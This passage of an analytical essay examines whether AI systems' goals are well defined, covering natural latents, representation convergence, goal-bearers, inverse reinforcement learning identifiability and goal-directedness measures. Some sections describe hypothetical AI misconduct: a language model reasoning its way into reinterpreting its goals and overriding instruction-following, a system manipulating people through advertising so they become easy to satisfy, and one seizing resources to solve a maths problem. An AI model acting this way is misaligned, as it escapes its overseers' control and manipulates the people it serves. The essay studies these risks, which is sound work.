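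A reviewer of the post suggested building the translation in from the start. The agent would have a permanent core model, vague about most of what happens, and rewards that depend only on the core model's states. It would consider only theories of the world that come with a map into that core. This has the same form as de Blanc's U(φ(s)), except that the agent never has to find φ after its model changes. However, the agent can't accept any theory that has no such map, and somebody still has to choose the core.

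### Whether "human values" has one referent

A commenter on Wentworth's post thought Wentworth was asking for something that doesn't exist, because a person can be described at many levels and the values we attribute to her depend on the description. The commenter compared this to approximating pi with a fraction. Three is easy to remember, 22/7 is closer, and 355/113 is closer still, but none of them is the true approximation.

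Wentworth accepted that people can interpret the same body as wanting different things at different levels of description, but he denied that this leaves "human values" without a unique referent. He imagined building a robot and writing a utility function into its program. An engineer who studied its circuits might attribute one goal to it, and another who studied its machine code might attribute a different one. The phrase "the utility function I hard-coded into the robot" is still clear, because it specifies the level of description.

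This is a good reply to the claim that many descriptions imply no referent, and it resembles Frege's point about the pack of cards. But it doesn't show that "human values" specifies a level in the same way, because the robot's builder can point to something he wrote, whereas nobody wrote a utility function into a human being. The commenter had already made a similar point, that people have to identify their values by how those values affect behaviour, which depends on how one divides behaviour up. Wentworth conceded that even in the robot's case, saying exactly which physical thing the phrase refers to is another instance of the pointers problem.

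### Concepts that different minds might share

The difficulty would shrink if people and AI systems tended to arrive at the same concepts. Wentworth (2021), in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, conjectured that most of the high-level concepts people use are "natural". According to *Abstractions are not Natural*, a critical post, this means that a wide variety of cognitive systems should converge on them because they compactly summarize the information useful for prediction. There is some support for this in how babies learn words. They can learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down what it might mean before they hear it.

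Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, proved a theorem about when such a translation is guaranteed. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world but may explain them with different latent variables. Each agent's latent must satisfy mediation, which means that once its value is known, one part provides no further information about the other. Bob's latent is guaranteed to determine Alice's, whichever mediating latent he uses, exactly when hers also satisfies redundancy, which means that either part alone is enough to work out its value. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that meets both conditions a natural latent.

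The proof starts from the fact that anything Alice can work out from either part alone is information the two parts share. All of it has to pass through Bob's latent, so his latent must contain it. Conversely, Bob could use either part of the world as his latent, and Alice's guarantee holds in both cases only if each part alone determines her latent.

Temperature is one of their examples. In a gas at equilibrium, measurements of any sizeable chunk give almost the same temperature, and chunks that are far enough apart are approximately independent apart from that shared temperature. Any quantum model that explains how distant parts of the gas are related must therefore contain the temperature in some form, whether or not it includes atoms. This means de Blanc's agent is more likely to keep its goal than he suggested.

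The theorem doesn't guarantee that a natural latent exists, and often none does. An exact one requires a quantity that each part determines with certainty and that accounts for everything the parts have in common. It also requires Alice and Bob to agree on how to divide the world into parts. Chairs look like a hard case for the wider hypothesis, because stools, rocking chairs and aircraft seats have little in common except that one person can sit on them, and a mind without a body might have no use for that.

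A further problem arises when the conditions hold only approximately, as they nearly always do. Wentworth and Lorell describe someone who flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and does the same again. The two results usually match, and the remaining uncertainty about the first, given the second batch of flips, is only 0.058 bits. But this figure is an average, and almost all of the uncertainty comes from the 6 per cent of cases in which the coin's bias is within about 0.03 of fair. In those cases, the first result is nearly as uncertain as a fair coin toss. Similarly, a concept could translate almost perfectly on average but fail for pure carbon-13 diamonds, which hardly affect the average because nobody comes across them. The two sets of values for diamond differ in those cases.

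Neural networks, which represent each input as a long list of numbers, also provide evidence. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that these representations become more alike as networks grow, even if one network works with images and another with text. Gröger, Wen and Brbić found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that size alone can produce much of this apparent likeness. Longer lists of numbers resemble each other more by chance. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks give them more chances to find a good one.

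To correct for this, they shuffled the inputs, so that one network's representation of a picture was paired with the other's representation of unrelated text, and measured how much similarity was left. After this correction, measures that compare the overall arrangement of the representations mostly stopped showing convergence. The two networks' representations still matched in which inputs were nearest neighbours, but not in how far apart those inputs were.

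Later papers dispute how to read this result. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the two groups of measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows that correcting for the search over layers can itself remove a trend in overall similarity, so the question of wider convergence remains open.

Even the result that survived provides little evidence about goals. Two networks could both place huskies next to wolves and still draw the line between dogs and wild animals in different places, and a goal of protecting dogs depends on that line. The networks also learned from data that people made, which may account for part of the agreement. The mathematical side needs more work too. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, a June 2026 post by somebody learning the theory of natural latents, criticizes the literature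 for large gaps and too few precisely worked examples.

### What a utility function needs around it

Even if the translation succeeds and a program contains a utility function in exactly the right terms, that function may have no effect on what the program does. *Telopheme, telophore, and telotect* (2023), a self-published essay by the AI alignment researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, describes a utility function without a telophore, or goal-bearer, as "just an inscription on a box". Benson-Tilsen calls the part of a mind that determines its ultimate effects on the world a telopheme, from the Greek for "goal" and "say". The telophore is everything else needed for the telopheme to have those effects.

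The telophore is supposed to be the smallest set of things needed to explain an agent's effects. It has to include more than a procedure for making decisions, since an agent can't bring about what it wants without predicting what its actions will do. But one needn't know every detail of the agent's world model, only that it predicts the results of actions correctly. The telophore can also extend beyond the machine. If a person can modify an AI system however she likes, its goals last only as long as she leaves them alone. An explanation of the system's effects then has to include her, so specifying the context includes specifying the boundary of the agent.

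In a comment below the essay, Benson-Tilsen describes picking up some blueberries and asks where in him the value is. It doesn't seem to be in his hands, but his hands have shaped the circuits that control them. His visual system has become quick to notice blueberries. To like blueberries he has to know what they are, and he knows that through dealing with them. He allows that he would have learned to refer to blueberries just as well with different but equally versatile hands, though he would still need something that does the job of hands.

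This example is persuasive about how he came to have the goal, but less so about what the goal consists of. A man who loses the use of his hands can still want blueberries. Wanting them does require lungs, yet nobody would say that lungs are part of the value. The example supports the weaker conclusion that a goal about blueberries needs some present or past connection between the agent and blueberries.

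Benson-Tilsen later doubted his own distinction. An agent in an ontological crisis has to decide how to apply its old values to its new model, and it may have preferences about how to do that. In a note added to the essay, he says these preferences have to count as part of the telopheme because they help determine what the agent ends up doing. But they may draw on everything else in the mind, and in that case he thinks the idea of a telopheme is "just confused". He added in a comment that some people value certain ways of thinking for their own sake, which also makes it harder to separate the goal from the rest of the mind.

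His doubts bear on the diamond example. If the agent already has a settled way of extending its values, then there is a fact about whether it wants carbon-13, even though the number 1 in its old utility function didn't determine the answer. An observer would have to study how the agent revises its model to find that fact. If the agent has no such procedure, there is not yet a fact about whether it wants carbon-13.

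### Goals that apply only on a small scale

A model can also grow in scope without any of its concepts changing. In an online discussion of his work, Richard Ngo suggested that many of an AI system's goals might be defined only within ordinary limits, as he thinks his own goal is when he wants to put a cup on a table. He has a certain cup, a certain table and certain kinds of action in mind, and if he first had to bring about world peace, he would give up. He doesn't think this shows that he has safe values. Someone who wants a coffee could slightly raise the chance of getting one by ordering ten, but most people never think of the goal as maximising a probability.

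Ngo applied this to a well-known thought experiment in which an AI system with the goal of settling the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, converts the solar system into computers. He objected that the thought experiment doesn't explain what it means to give a system a goal. If trainers reward a system for solving problems, and it never has an opportunity to seize resources, the training fits a goal of solving problems by any means and a goal of solving them by thinking equally well.

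One reader replied that a system that thinks about a proof and a system that conquers the galaxy to find one have the same goal, and that the second is more of an agent. If so, the first system merely lacks ability or imagination, and making it more capable should make it more dangerous. But if its goal is limited to thinking, extra ability should only make it better at mathematics. Nobody could tell which is true by watching the system in its original training.

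Ngo's idea offers limited reassurance, because an agent still has to act in situations where its goal doesn't apply. A person with the cup can fall back on habit and many other values, but an AI system might have nothing suitable, or might extend its goal to the new situation. Ngo expects that goals learned in training will often generalise to larger scales, as some human ambitions have, even though evolution never selected people for caring about distant centuries.

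Seth Herd, another alignment researcher, described how an agent might make that extension by itself in a scenario he also self-published in 2025. He imagines a language model that is helpful, ethical and good at long tasks, trained to reason carefully about what its users want and to check whether each subgoal serves the larger goal. Herd thinks it will eventually examine what larger goal following users' instructions serves. It may then consider what its values would imply in situations far outside its training, such as if it ran the world. If it has a lasting memory, one unusual conclusion could affect everything it does afterwards.

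A commenter answered that thinking about a goal is different from changing it. People can ask themselves why they get thirsty, but they can't decide to stop getting thirsty, and training may have made following instructions equally basic to a language model. Herd replied that hunger strikers still feel hungry but refuse to eat because they have adopted a goal they consider more important. The example shows that an adopted goal can override a built-in one, but hunger strikers are rare, so it doesn't show that this happens often.

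Herd also began to write of the model "reinterpreting" its goals as well as changing them. The two are hard to tell apart. In another discussion, Ngo imagined someone who wants a particular gear in a machine to keep turning. She learns that it drives the piston, and from then on she wants whichever gear drives the piston to turn, even if a mechanic replaces the original. His opponent said that she had only discovered what she valued all along. What she does before and after the replacement fits this account, but it also fits the account that her goal changed. Choosing between them would require evidence that her earlier state already favoured one answer about which gear should turn, for example that she would have given that answer the first time anyone asked.

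Each step in Herd's argument is plausible but has little evidence behind it, and he says repeatedly that he isn't sure how things would turn out. He had found no study that directly tested what happens when a model reasons about its top-level goals. The closest, from 2024, tested whether models of the GPT-4 generation return sensibly from a subgoal to the goal above it. In a trial conversation he ran, Claude Opus 4.1 raised the idea of preventing its future self from reinterpreting its goals without being prompted. One conversation is very weak evidence, but it suggests an experiment in which a model is asked how its instructions apply in a range of far-fetched situations, reasons at length about its goals, and is then asked again. Experimenters have already found trained networks whose goals diverge from the intended ones in new surroundings, but in those cases someone else changed the surroundings,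 while the model Herd describes would reach new situations through its own reasoning.

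## What can be proved about inferring goals from behaviour

An observer usually has to infer an agent's goal from what the agent does. In *Aligned with Whom?*, a paper about whose goals AI systems should serve, Korinek and Balwit (2022) argue that an agent's fully specified goals determine its actions in a given environment, except where two actions are equally good. They argue that observers can also translate actions back into goals, though people's competing goals make this harder in practice. Mathematicians can test this claim under ideal conditions by supposing that the observer knows everything the agent would do and asking whether only one goal fits.

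### Inverse reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is used to find a policy from a reward function, and inverse reinforcement learning is used to find the reward function from a policy or a record of behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They hoped it would help machines learn skills from demonstrations and scientists find out what a natural system is optimising.

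A reward function is potentially more useful than a copy of the agent's policy. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, cite the economist Robert Lucas, who warned that people's behaviour patterns change when government policies change. To predict behaviour in a changed environment, an observer needs to know what people were trying to get. For example, someone who has memorised a driver's turns but doesn't know her destination can't predict which way she will go when a road closes.

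The usual setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward that comes one step later counts for γ times as much. An optimal policy maximises the expected total of discounted rewards.

Ng and Russell found that the problem of inferring a reward from a policy has too many solutions. Zero reward, like zero utility, makes every policy optimal, so it fits both a robot that drives to its charger and one that drives into a wall. They suggested choosing a reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible. This excludes zero reward, but it doesn't establish that the chosen reward is the agent's own, because an agent may care very little about the difference between its options.

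### Rewards that look different and fit the same policy

Less trivial rewards can also fit the same policy. Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell described a large family of them in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, called its potential. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, replace its reward R with

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

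This change, known as potential-based shaping, never affects which policies are optimal.

For example, suppose a robot can be in a corridor or at a charging dock, and at each step it can stay or move to the other place. R is 1 for every step that ends at the dock and 0 for every step that ends in the corridor, and γ is ½. The best policy is to go to the dock and stay there, which earns 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. Now suppose the corridor has a potential of 0 and the dock has one of −4. Under the new reward, entering the dock earns 1 + ½(−4) − 0 = −1, and leaving it earns 0 + 0 − (−4) = 4. The totals below assume that the robot acts optimally after the step shown.

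| Step | R | R′ | Total under R | Total under R′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor to dock | 1 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Stay in corridor | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Stay at dock | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Dock to corridor | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

Under R′, the total reward is still higher for going to the dock than for staying out, by 2 to 1, and higher for staying in the dock than for leaving, by 6 to 5. Someone who looked only at the single-step rewards would think that this robot preferred the corridor, because entering the dock gives −1 while staying out gives 0, and leaving the dock gives more than staying there.

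The potentials don't change how plans from the same starting state rank, because they cancel along the way. Arriving in a state adds γ times its potential. The next step subtracts the full potential, but that step is discounted by a further factor of γ, so the two amounts are equal. Only the starting state's potential is left, and it is subtracted from the total of every plan that starts there. In the table, both totals from the corridor stay the same and both totals from the dock rise by 4. Klassen's (2016) slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations* give the full proof.

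Bonuses that are not potential-based can change behaviour completely. Klassen's slides describe a program learning to ride a bicycle. Its designers rewarded it for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles around its starting point. A potential-based bonus would have taken the reward back whenever it rode away from the goal.

### What more situations add

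Suppose a robot enters a room and turns left, toward a charger and a light. It may want either, and watching it repeat the turn won't show which, no matter how often it does so. In a second room, the charger is on the right and the light is on the left. If the robot turns right, it wasn't after the light, and it doesn't simply turn left everywhere. If it turns left, the observer can rule out the charger but needs a third room to tell whether the robot wants the light or turns left out of habit.

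This reasoning assumes that the robot has the same goal in both rooms. If its goal could change with the room, it might have wanted the light in the first and the charger in the second. The theorems about identifying rewards (recovering them uniquely or up to harmless differences) make the same assumption. They show what an observer can learn about a goal that stays the same across environments, so they aren't evidence that goals stay the same.

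*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) proves how much an observer can learn about a person's rewards by choosing the person's tasks. In the paper's model, the person has a fixed, private reward for each state, such as a driver's concern for courtesy. Each task adds a known reward, for example for parking the car, and the person always acts optimally for the sum of the two.

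The method finds a person's private reward for each state by binary search. The observer builds an environment in which the person starts in a random state and can either stay there or move to a reference state worth 0. If she stays when the task adds no reward, the state is worth at least 0 to her. The observer then makes the task subtract ½ for being there. If she now leaves, the state is worth between 0 and ½. Each task halves the range for every state at once, so if the private rewards lie between −1 and 1, ten tasks locate each of them to within about 0.002.

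Nobody who studies people has this much control over them. When researchers don't choose the tasks, there is no general guarantee that they can identify a person's reward, because every task might be the same. An AI system could then learn to copy the person without ever finding out her reward. Amin and colleagues prove that such a system can make only a limited number of serious errors before it has learned enough, and that this limit grows roughly with the square of the number of states. But the errors can come at any time, so a long run without any may only mean that the tasks have been alike.

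Cao and colleagues need as few as two environments, but they assume a particular kind of imperfect agent, one that maximises its reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random. The observer knows the bonus's weight, λ. The agent takes every action some of the time and better actions more often, so the observer can work out from the frequencies how much better one action is than another. If λ is 1, the agent takes an action about 2.7 times as often as one whose total of reward and bonus is lower by 1.

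A single environment still isn't enough. Let π be the observed policy, and choose any function v that gives each state a number. The reward

f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

produces exactly π, where E[v(s′)] is the average of v over the possible next states. The function v turns out to be the value of each state, meaning the total that the agent can expect from there on, including the bonus for randomness. The policy doesn't reveal it. The robot with the dock has four unknown rewards, for two actions in each of two places, but its policy contains only two independent numbers, the probability of moving from each place. That leaves two numbers free, one for each state. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends such results to much more general sets of states and actions. It finds that the reward remains unknown up to shaping, and that it can also take any value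 in situations that the agent has no chance of reaching.

Observing the robot in a second environment can show which reward it has. Suppose the reward depends on the robot's location and the command it chooses, and its wheels are jammed so that neither command moves it. With reward R, the robot will prefer "move" in the corridor (1 against 0) and "stay" at the dock (1 against 0). With R′, it will prefer "stay" in the corridor (0 against −1) and "move" at the dock (4 against 3). Changing the discount factor also distinguishes the two rewards. If γ is 0, only the next step counts, and a robot with R′ and working wheels leaves the dock.

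Cao and colleagues prove that observing an agent's behaviour in two environments, or under two discount factors, identifies its reward up to a constant, provided that the two differ enough in a precise sense. The theorem also allows that no single reward fits both policies, in which case the observer would know that one of the assumptions was false. The false assumption might be that the agent has the same goal in both environments, so behaviour can be evidence against a context-free goal. But it could equally be the assumption about how the agent chooses.

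The result also depends on which variables the reward can take into account. If the reward can also depend on where each step ends, the robot gets the same reward for either command when its wheels are jammed. R and R′ then predict the same behaviour however the room changes, as long as the discount factor stays the same, so the ambiguity between them doesn't matter for predicting what the robot will do in a new room. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) systematically lists which changes to a reward each kind of data would fail to reveal and which of those changes matter for a given use.

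Observers can also compare several experts who share a reward. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) shows that each expert's behaviour gives a set of linear equations about the reward, and that observers can identify the reward up to a constant exactly when enough of those equations are independent. Adding identical experts in identical environments therefore doesn't help. Conditions of this kind assume complete knowledge of each expert's policy. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that when observers have only demonstrations, these conditions do not guarantee that a learned reward will work in a new environment.

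### Assumptions in place of more data

Economists have studied nearly the same problem under the name of dynamic discrete choice, and they often can't observe people in a second environment. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that the ambiguity doesn't come from any particular estimation method, so a better method won't remove it. The usual remedy is to fix some of the rewards by assumption, for instance by setting the reward for a certain action to 0 in every state. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) extends this to a wider class of assumptions. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), knowing some policy whose expected reward is 0 in every state is also enough.

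Suppose an observer assumes that the robot gets a reward of 0 for staying put in either place. Only one shaped version of R satisfies this assumption, and it gives 2 for entering the dock and −2 for leaving. It fits everything the robot does in the original room. But if the robot actually gets 1 for every step it spends at the dock, the assumption is false, and it still produces a unique answer, which is wrong.

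The model may also leave out something that affects the agent. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people travel, warns that the inferred reward can then include the effects of people's beliefs or constraints. For example, a commuter who hasn't heard about a new bridge will seem to prefer the longer route.

Inferring goals is harder still when other agents are involved. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) considers games in which one player responds to another. One fixed pair of policies can be too little data to recover a player's reward exactly, and the paper finds that it can also be too little to identify a reward that leads to approximately the same responses. These recent papers extend the earlier results to new settings and make the assumptions more flexible, but none of them removes the need for varied data or assumptions.

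### When the observer doesn't know how rational the agent is

All these results assume that the observer knows how the agent turns its goal into actions. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. The planner includes all the person's biases, forgetfulness and mistakes. The observer knows only the resulting policy, π = p(R), and has to infer both R and p from it.

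Their first theorem is that any reward is compatible with any policy π. A planner may ignore the reward and always return π, so for every reward there is a planner that produces π. Observing the agent in every possible situation doesn't help, because it only reveals π.

The planner can also reverse the reward. For any planner p, define a planner −p by −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R), so −p with reward −R produces the same behaviour as p with reward R. For example, a robot that wants to reach the charger and always takes the best route behaves exactly like one that wants to avoid the charger and always takes the worst possible steps to do so. Moving the charger or jamming the wheels can't distinguish them, because maximising R and minimising −R are the same in every environment.

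An assistant that accepted the reversed account of a person would work against everything she wanted. It also can't rule out a large loss by hedging between possible rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that if every reward remains possible, then whatever the assistant does, its loss under some reward is at least half of the worst possible loss.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

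Scientists always have many theories that fit their data, and they usually prefer the simpler ones. It seems much simpler to say that the robot wants the charger than to say that it hates the charger and fails disastrously to avoid it. Armstrong and Mindermann test this intuition by defining the complexity of a planner and reward as the length of the shortest program that produces them.

They consider some pairs that nobody would accept as an account of a person. One combines zero reward with a planner that always returns π. Another combines a planner that takes whichever action gives the most immediate reward with a reward of 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else. This reward is much like the utility function over histories that can be constructed to make any given policy optimal. Both pairs are easy to construct from π, and π is easy to compute from the true pair by applying the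 planner to the reward. A program for the true pair therefore needs only a few extra instructions to produce either absurd pair. If the shortest program for the true pair is a million bits long and the extra instructions take 100 bits, the shortest program for each absurd pair is at most 1,000,100 bits long. The reversed pair is even easier to produce from the true pair, because it requires only two minus signs.

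The argument holds only for programming languages that can express these steps briefly, as ordinary languages can. Someone could invent a language in which the single character 0 stands for the true pair, but they would have to know the true pair already. Counting running time as well as length doesn't help identify the true pair, since a planner that ignores its input takes no longer to run than the policy itself.

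This proof allows simplicity to favour the true pair, but only by a limited amount. A standard way of weighting theories by simplicity halves a theory's probability for every extra bit of program length, so an advantage of only 20 bits would make the true pair about a million times as probable as an absurd one. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the absurd pairs are simpler, because a true account of a person would have to include a great deal of detail about her biases, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Simplicity is least useful for ruling out the reversed pair, because writing "smallest" instead of "largest" hardly changes the length of a program.

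It is also possible that the shortest program for an absurd pair contains the true goal. If the shortest way to compute the robot's policy is to search for a route to the charger, then a planner that always returns this policy will contain that search. In the absurd pair, the search would be part of the planner and the reward would be zero. An observer who read the program could still find the goal of reaching the charger in it.

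### What the replies cost

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely or what counts as approximately rational. Observation alone can't supply these assumptions. People evidently share some of them, because they often agree about what somebody wants and when she is being irrational.

The very weak assumption that agents are generally better than chance at getting what they want is enough to exclude the reversed robot. Knowing one thing the agent wants can also help. If pain is bad for a woman and she avoids touching hot stoves, she isn't minimising her own reward, at least in that situation.

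Ordinary mistakes are harder to deal with. Suppose a man says he wants to lose weight but buys a cake every evening. He may want to lose weight but have little self-control, or he may want cake and say what he thinks people expect to hear. An assistant would hide the cake if it believed the first explanation and order more if it believed the second.

Many programs for inverse reinforcement learning assume that people choose better options more often and that their mistakes are random. If a man puts a cake in his basket every evening out of weakness of will, such a program would infer that he wants cake, because random mistakes wouldn't be so regular. Programmers can include weakness of will in the planner, but Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability And Misspecification In Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider it practically impossible for a simple model to capture fully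 how people's behaviour depends on their preferences. The main drawback of relying on an assumption about rationality is that, if it is wrong, more data may just lead the program to assign a higher probability to the wrong reward.

The problem is worse if the program can influence the behaviour it learns from. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of manipulative advertisements, after which a system may conclude from people's purchases that they really like the product. The purchases fit both a rational person who wants the product and a person whose judgement the advertisement has overridden. A system that assigns even a small probability to the first explanation may gain, by its own measure, from turning people into customers who are easy to satisfy.

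The other main reply is to look inside the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who has a very strong hand and must either call Bob's bet or fold. Only one unlikely pair of cards would let Bob win, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win his money and be relying on the odds. Or she may be in love with him, want to flatter him by letting him win, and think his confidence means he will win. The two goals are exact opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call.

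Her algorithm could show which goal she has. She might estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it is above one half, or estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it is below one half. But the observer can tell these apart only by knowing which variable stands for her chance of winning, and brain states aren't labelled. The same problem arose with the frog, whose brain signal could stand for food or for small, dark, moving things. Using internal evidence therefore replaces an assumption about rationality with one about what internal states refer to, and the observer may have to look at the surroundings to settle that.

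Observers might also learn more by watching Alice play another hand, in which she can see Bob's cards. If she calls only when she is ahead, she probably wants the money. This is a good test if they already assume that she is reasonably competent at getting what she wants.

### Whether there is a fact to find

An agent's actions reveal its goals, up to harmless differences, if the environments vary enough, the goal stays the same and the observer knows how the agent chooses. Actions in a single given environment are not enough, so Korinek and Balwit are wrong to claim that they reveal the agent's goals.

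An observer can't tell whether the robot is seeking the charger or the light only because she lacks data. The two accounts predict different turns in the second room, even if nobody ever builds it. That she hasn't seen the robot there is no reason to think it has no definite goal.

No behaviour could decide between R and −R, so choosing between them needs an assumption. This would mean there is no fact about which is right only if having a goal were just a matter of behaviour. A shop that took £12 may have sold three cakes at £4 or four at £3. The total doesn't show which, but the shop still sold a definite number of cakes. Armstrong and Mindermann also assume that the person has a reward function, so it would be odd to use their theorem as proof that she doesn't.

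An agent might still have nothing inside it that corresponds to the cakes. If no part of a system represents or ranks outcomes, an observer may be free to divide its policy into a planner and a reward however is convenient. The theorem doesn't show whether people or AI systems are like this. Armstrong and Mindermann's evidence about human judgement is more relevant. People disagree about which choices are rational, sometimes change their minds when they hear an argument, and give different answers about their own values depending on the order of the questions. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that any particular division of a policy into planner and reward reflects the culture and history of whoever makes it. We would expect this if goals depended on the observer, but people also disagree about difficult questions that have answers.

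The reversed robot is probably not a problem for the idea that goals are definite. It makes little sense to say that a robot is trying to avoid the charger if it drives straight there in every possible room. The assumption that excludes this account may simply be part of what people mean by "goal". The man with the cake gives more reason for doubt, because both accounts of him describe something a person could be trying to do. If somebody emptied his cupboard and he felt relieved, that would be some evidence that he wanted to lose weight, but only on the assumption that people tend to feel relieved when they get what they want.

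## Formal definitions and measures of goal-directedness

Researchers who study inverse reinforcement learning usually assume that an agent has a reward function and try to infer it. Others have tried to calculate whether a system has a goal at all, or how strongly it pursues one. Every such calculation needs some input besides the system itself, such as a list of possible goals. If reasonable people can supply different inputs and get different answers, that is some evidence that goals depend on the observer, unless the data also show that some inputs are better than others.

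### Agents against devices

*Agents and Devices* compares two explanations of how an object moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The first is that the object is a device, which looks up each move in a table based only on its last move and what is in the square ahead. There are four moves and six kinds of square, so each table has 24 entries, and there are about 280 trillion possible tables. The second is that the object is an agent that wants to reach one of the balloons and usually takes a best move towards it. Both explanations allow for random mistakes.

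Each explanation assigns the observed path a probability, averaged over all the tables or all the balloons. The observer starts equally confident in the two explanations and updates by Bayes' rule. If the path is ten times as probable for an agent as for a device, her odds that the object is an agent become ten to one. The table below gives the negative natural logarithm of each probability, so lower numbers mean better predictions, and a difference of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

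| Path | Device | Agent | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

These verdicts are sensible, but they depend on which goals are on the list. Somebody might say that the object that turns at walls wants to avoid them, but the calculation doesn't include that goal because the only goals on the list are balloons.

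In another trial, the object heads for one balloon, then turns round before reaching it and goes to a different one. The device explanation scores 64.5, where lower is better. The explanation that the object is an agent with a single fixed goal scores 92.1, so the odds are about a trillion to one that the object is a device. If the observer assumes that agents can occasionally change goals, the agent explanation scores 30.3, and the odds become about 700 trillion to one that the object is an agent.

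*Agents and Devices* calls its result a subjective probability, and in this trial the verdict depends on which explanations the observer considers. Someone who considered all three would choose the agent that changes goals, because it predicts the path far better than the others do. The first observer had not thought of it. More evidence can overcome a bias against an explanation, but only if the observer considers that explanation.

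One remedy is to list every possible device and give shorter programs more weight. The list then includes programs that work out the best route to a balloon, so the agent explanation can beat the device explanation by at most a fixed amount, which depends on the length of the program that turns goals into moves. Giving less weight to slow programs largely removes this limit, but it may make everything look like an agent, because the agent explanation is not penalized for its planning. *Agents and Devices* suggests compensating by doubling the penalty for a goal's length, but the observer has to choose that figure because the data don't determine it.

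### Measuring the pursuit of a stated goal

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox et al., 2024) proposes a graded measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It measures how much better one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that the system pursues a stated goal than by assuming that it acts at random.

Their example is a mouse with a piece of cheese to its left or right, each equally often. The mouse can tell which side the cheese is on and moves one way or the other. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it has a utility of −1. A perfect cheese-seeker would always move towards the cheese, but a clumsy mouse may want cheese too, so MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of success that a mouse could have. For each level, they take the most random policy that achieves it, which avoids assuming anything else about the mouse. For a single decision,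 these policies have the form

π_β(d | s) ∝ exp(β E[U | d, s]),

where s is the situation, d is the move and E[U | d, s] is the expected utility of that move. The number β says how strongly the policy favours better moves. At β = 0 the moves are random, and as β grows the policy approaches perfection.

The observer chooses the β that best predicts the mouse's actual policy, π, and compares its predictions with random guessing among the n available moves:

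MEG_U(π) = max_β E_π[ln π_β(d | s) − ln(1/n)].

E_π is the average over the situations and moves that occur when the mouse follows π. If there are several decisions, their terms are added. The result is in nats, a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits.

Suppose the mouse moves towards the cheese 90 per cent of the time. The best β predicts this rate, and the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's moves is 0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1, or about −0.33. Random guessing gives ln ½, or about −0.69, and the score is the difference, about 0.37 nats. A mouse that moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19, one that always does scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. These scores measure evidence. If an observer sees ten moves and nine are towards the cheese, the best cheese-seeking policy makes those moves about 40 times as probable as random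 movement does.

Doubling the utilities to 2 and −2 halves the best β but doesn't change the score. Reversing the utilities doesn't change the score either, so a mouse that avoids the cheese 90 per cent of the time also scores 0.37. MacDermott and colleagues mention that users could give such a mouse a negative score. But as with the reversed robot, a cheese-seeking mouse could be described as one that hates cheese and always fails to avoid it, and only a convention about what "pursuing" means rules that description out.

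The score is 0 if there is no cheese in the maze. Every move then has the same utility, so every β predicts random movement and assuming the goal does not improve the prediction. MacDermott and colleagues prove more generally that a system scores 0 for anything it cannot affect. They stress that a low score shows a lack of evidence for a goal and not necessarily the lack of one, so the mouse may still want cheese.

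A goal-directedness score depends heavily on the choice of target. An observer who doesn't know an agent's utility function can choose a target variable and take the highest score for any utility function of that variable. Suppose a mouse always turns left and finds cheese half the time. It scores 0 if the target is whether it gets the cheese, but 0.69, the maximum, if the target is the direction it turns, because a utility of 1 for turning left predicts its behaviour perfectly. With flexible enough utility functions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for its own actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore advise against measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces. Conversely, leaving out the variable that a system actually pursues makes its score misleadingly low.

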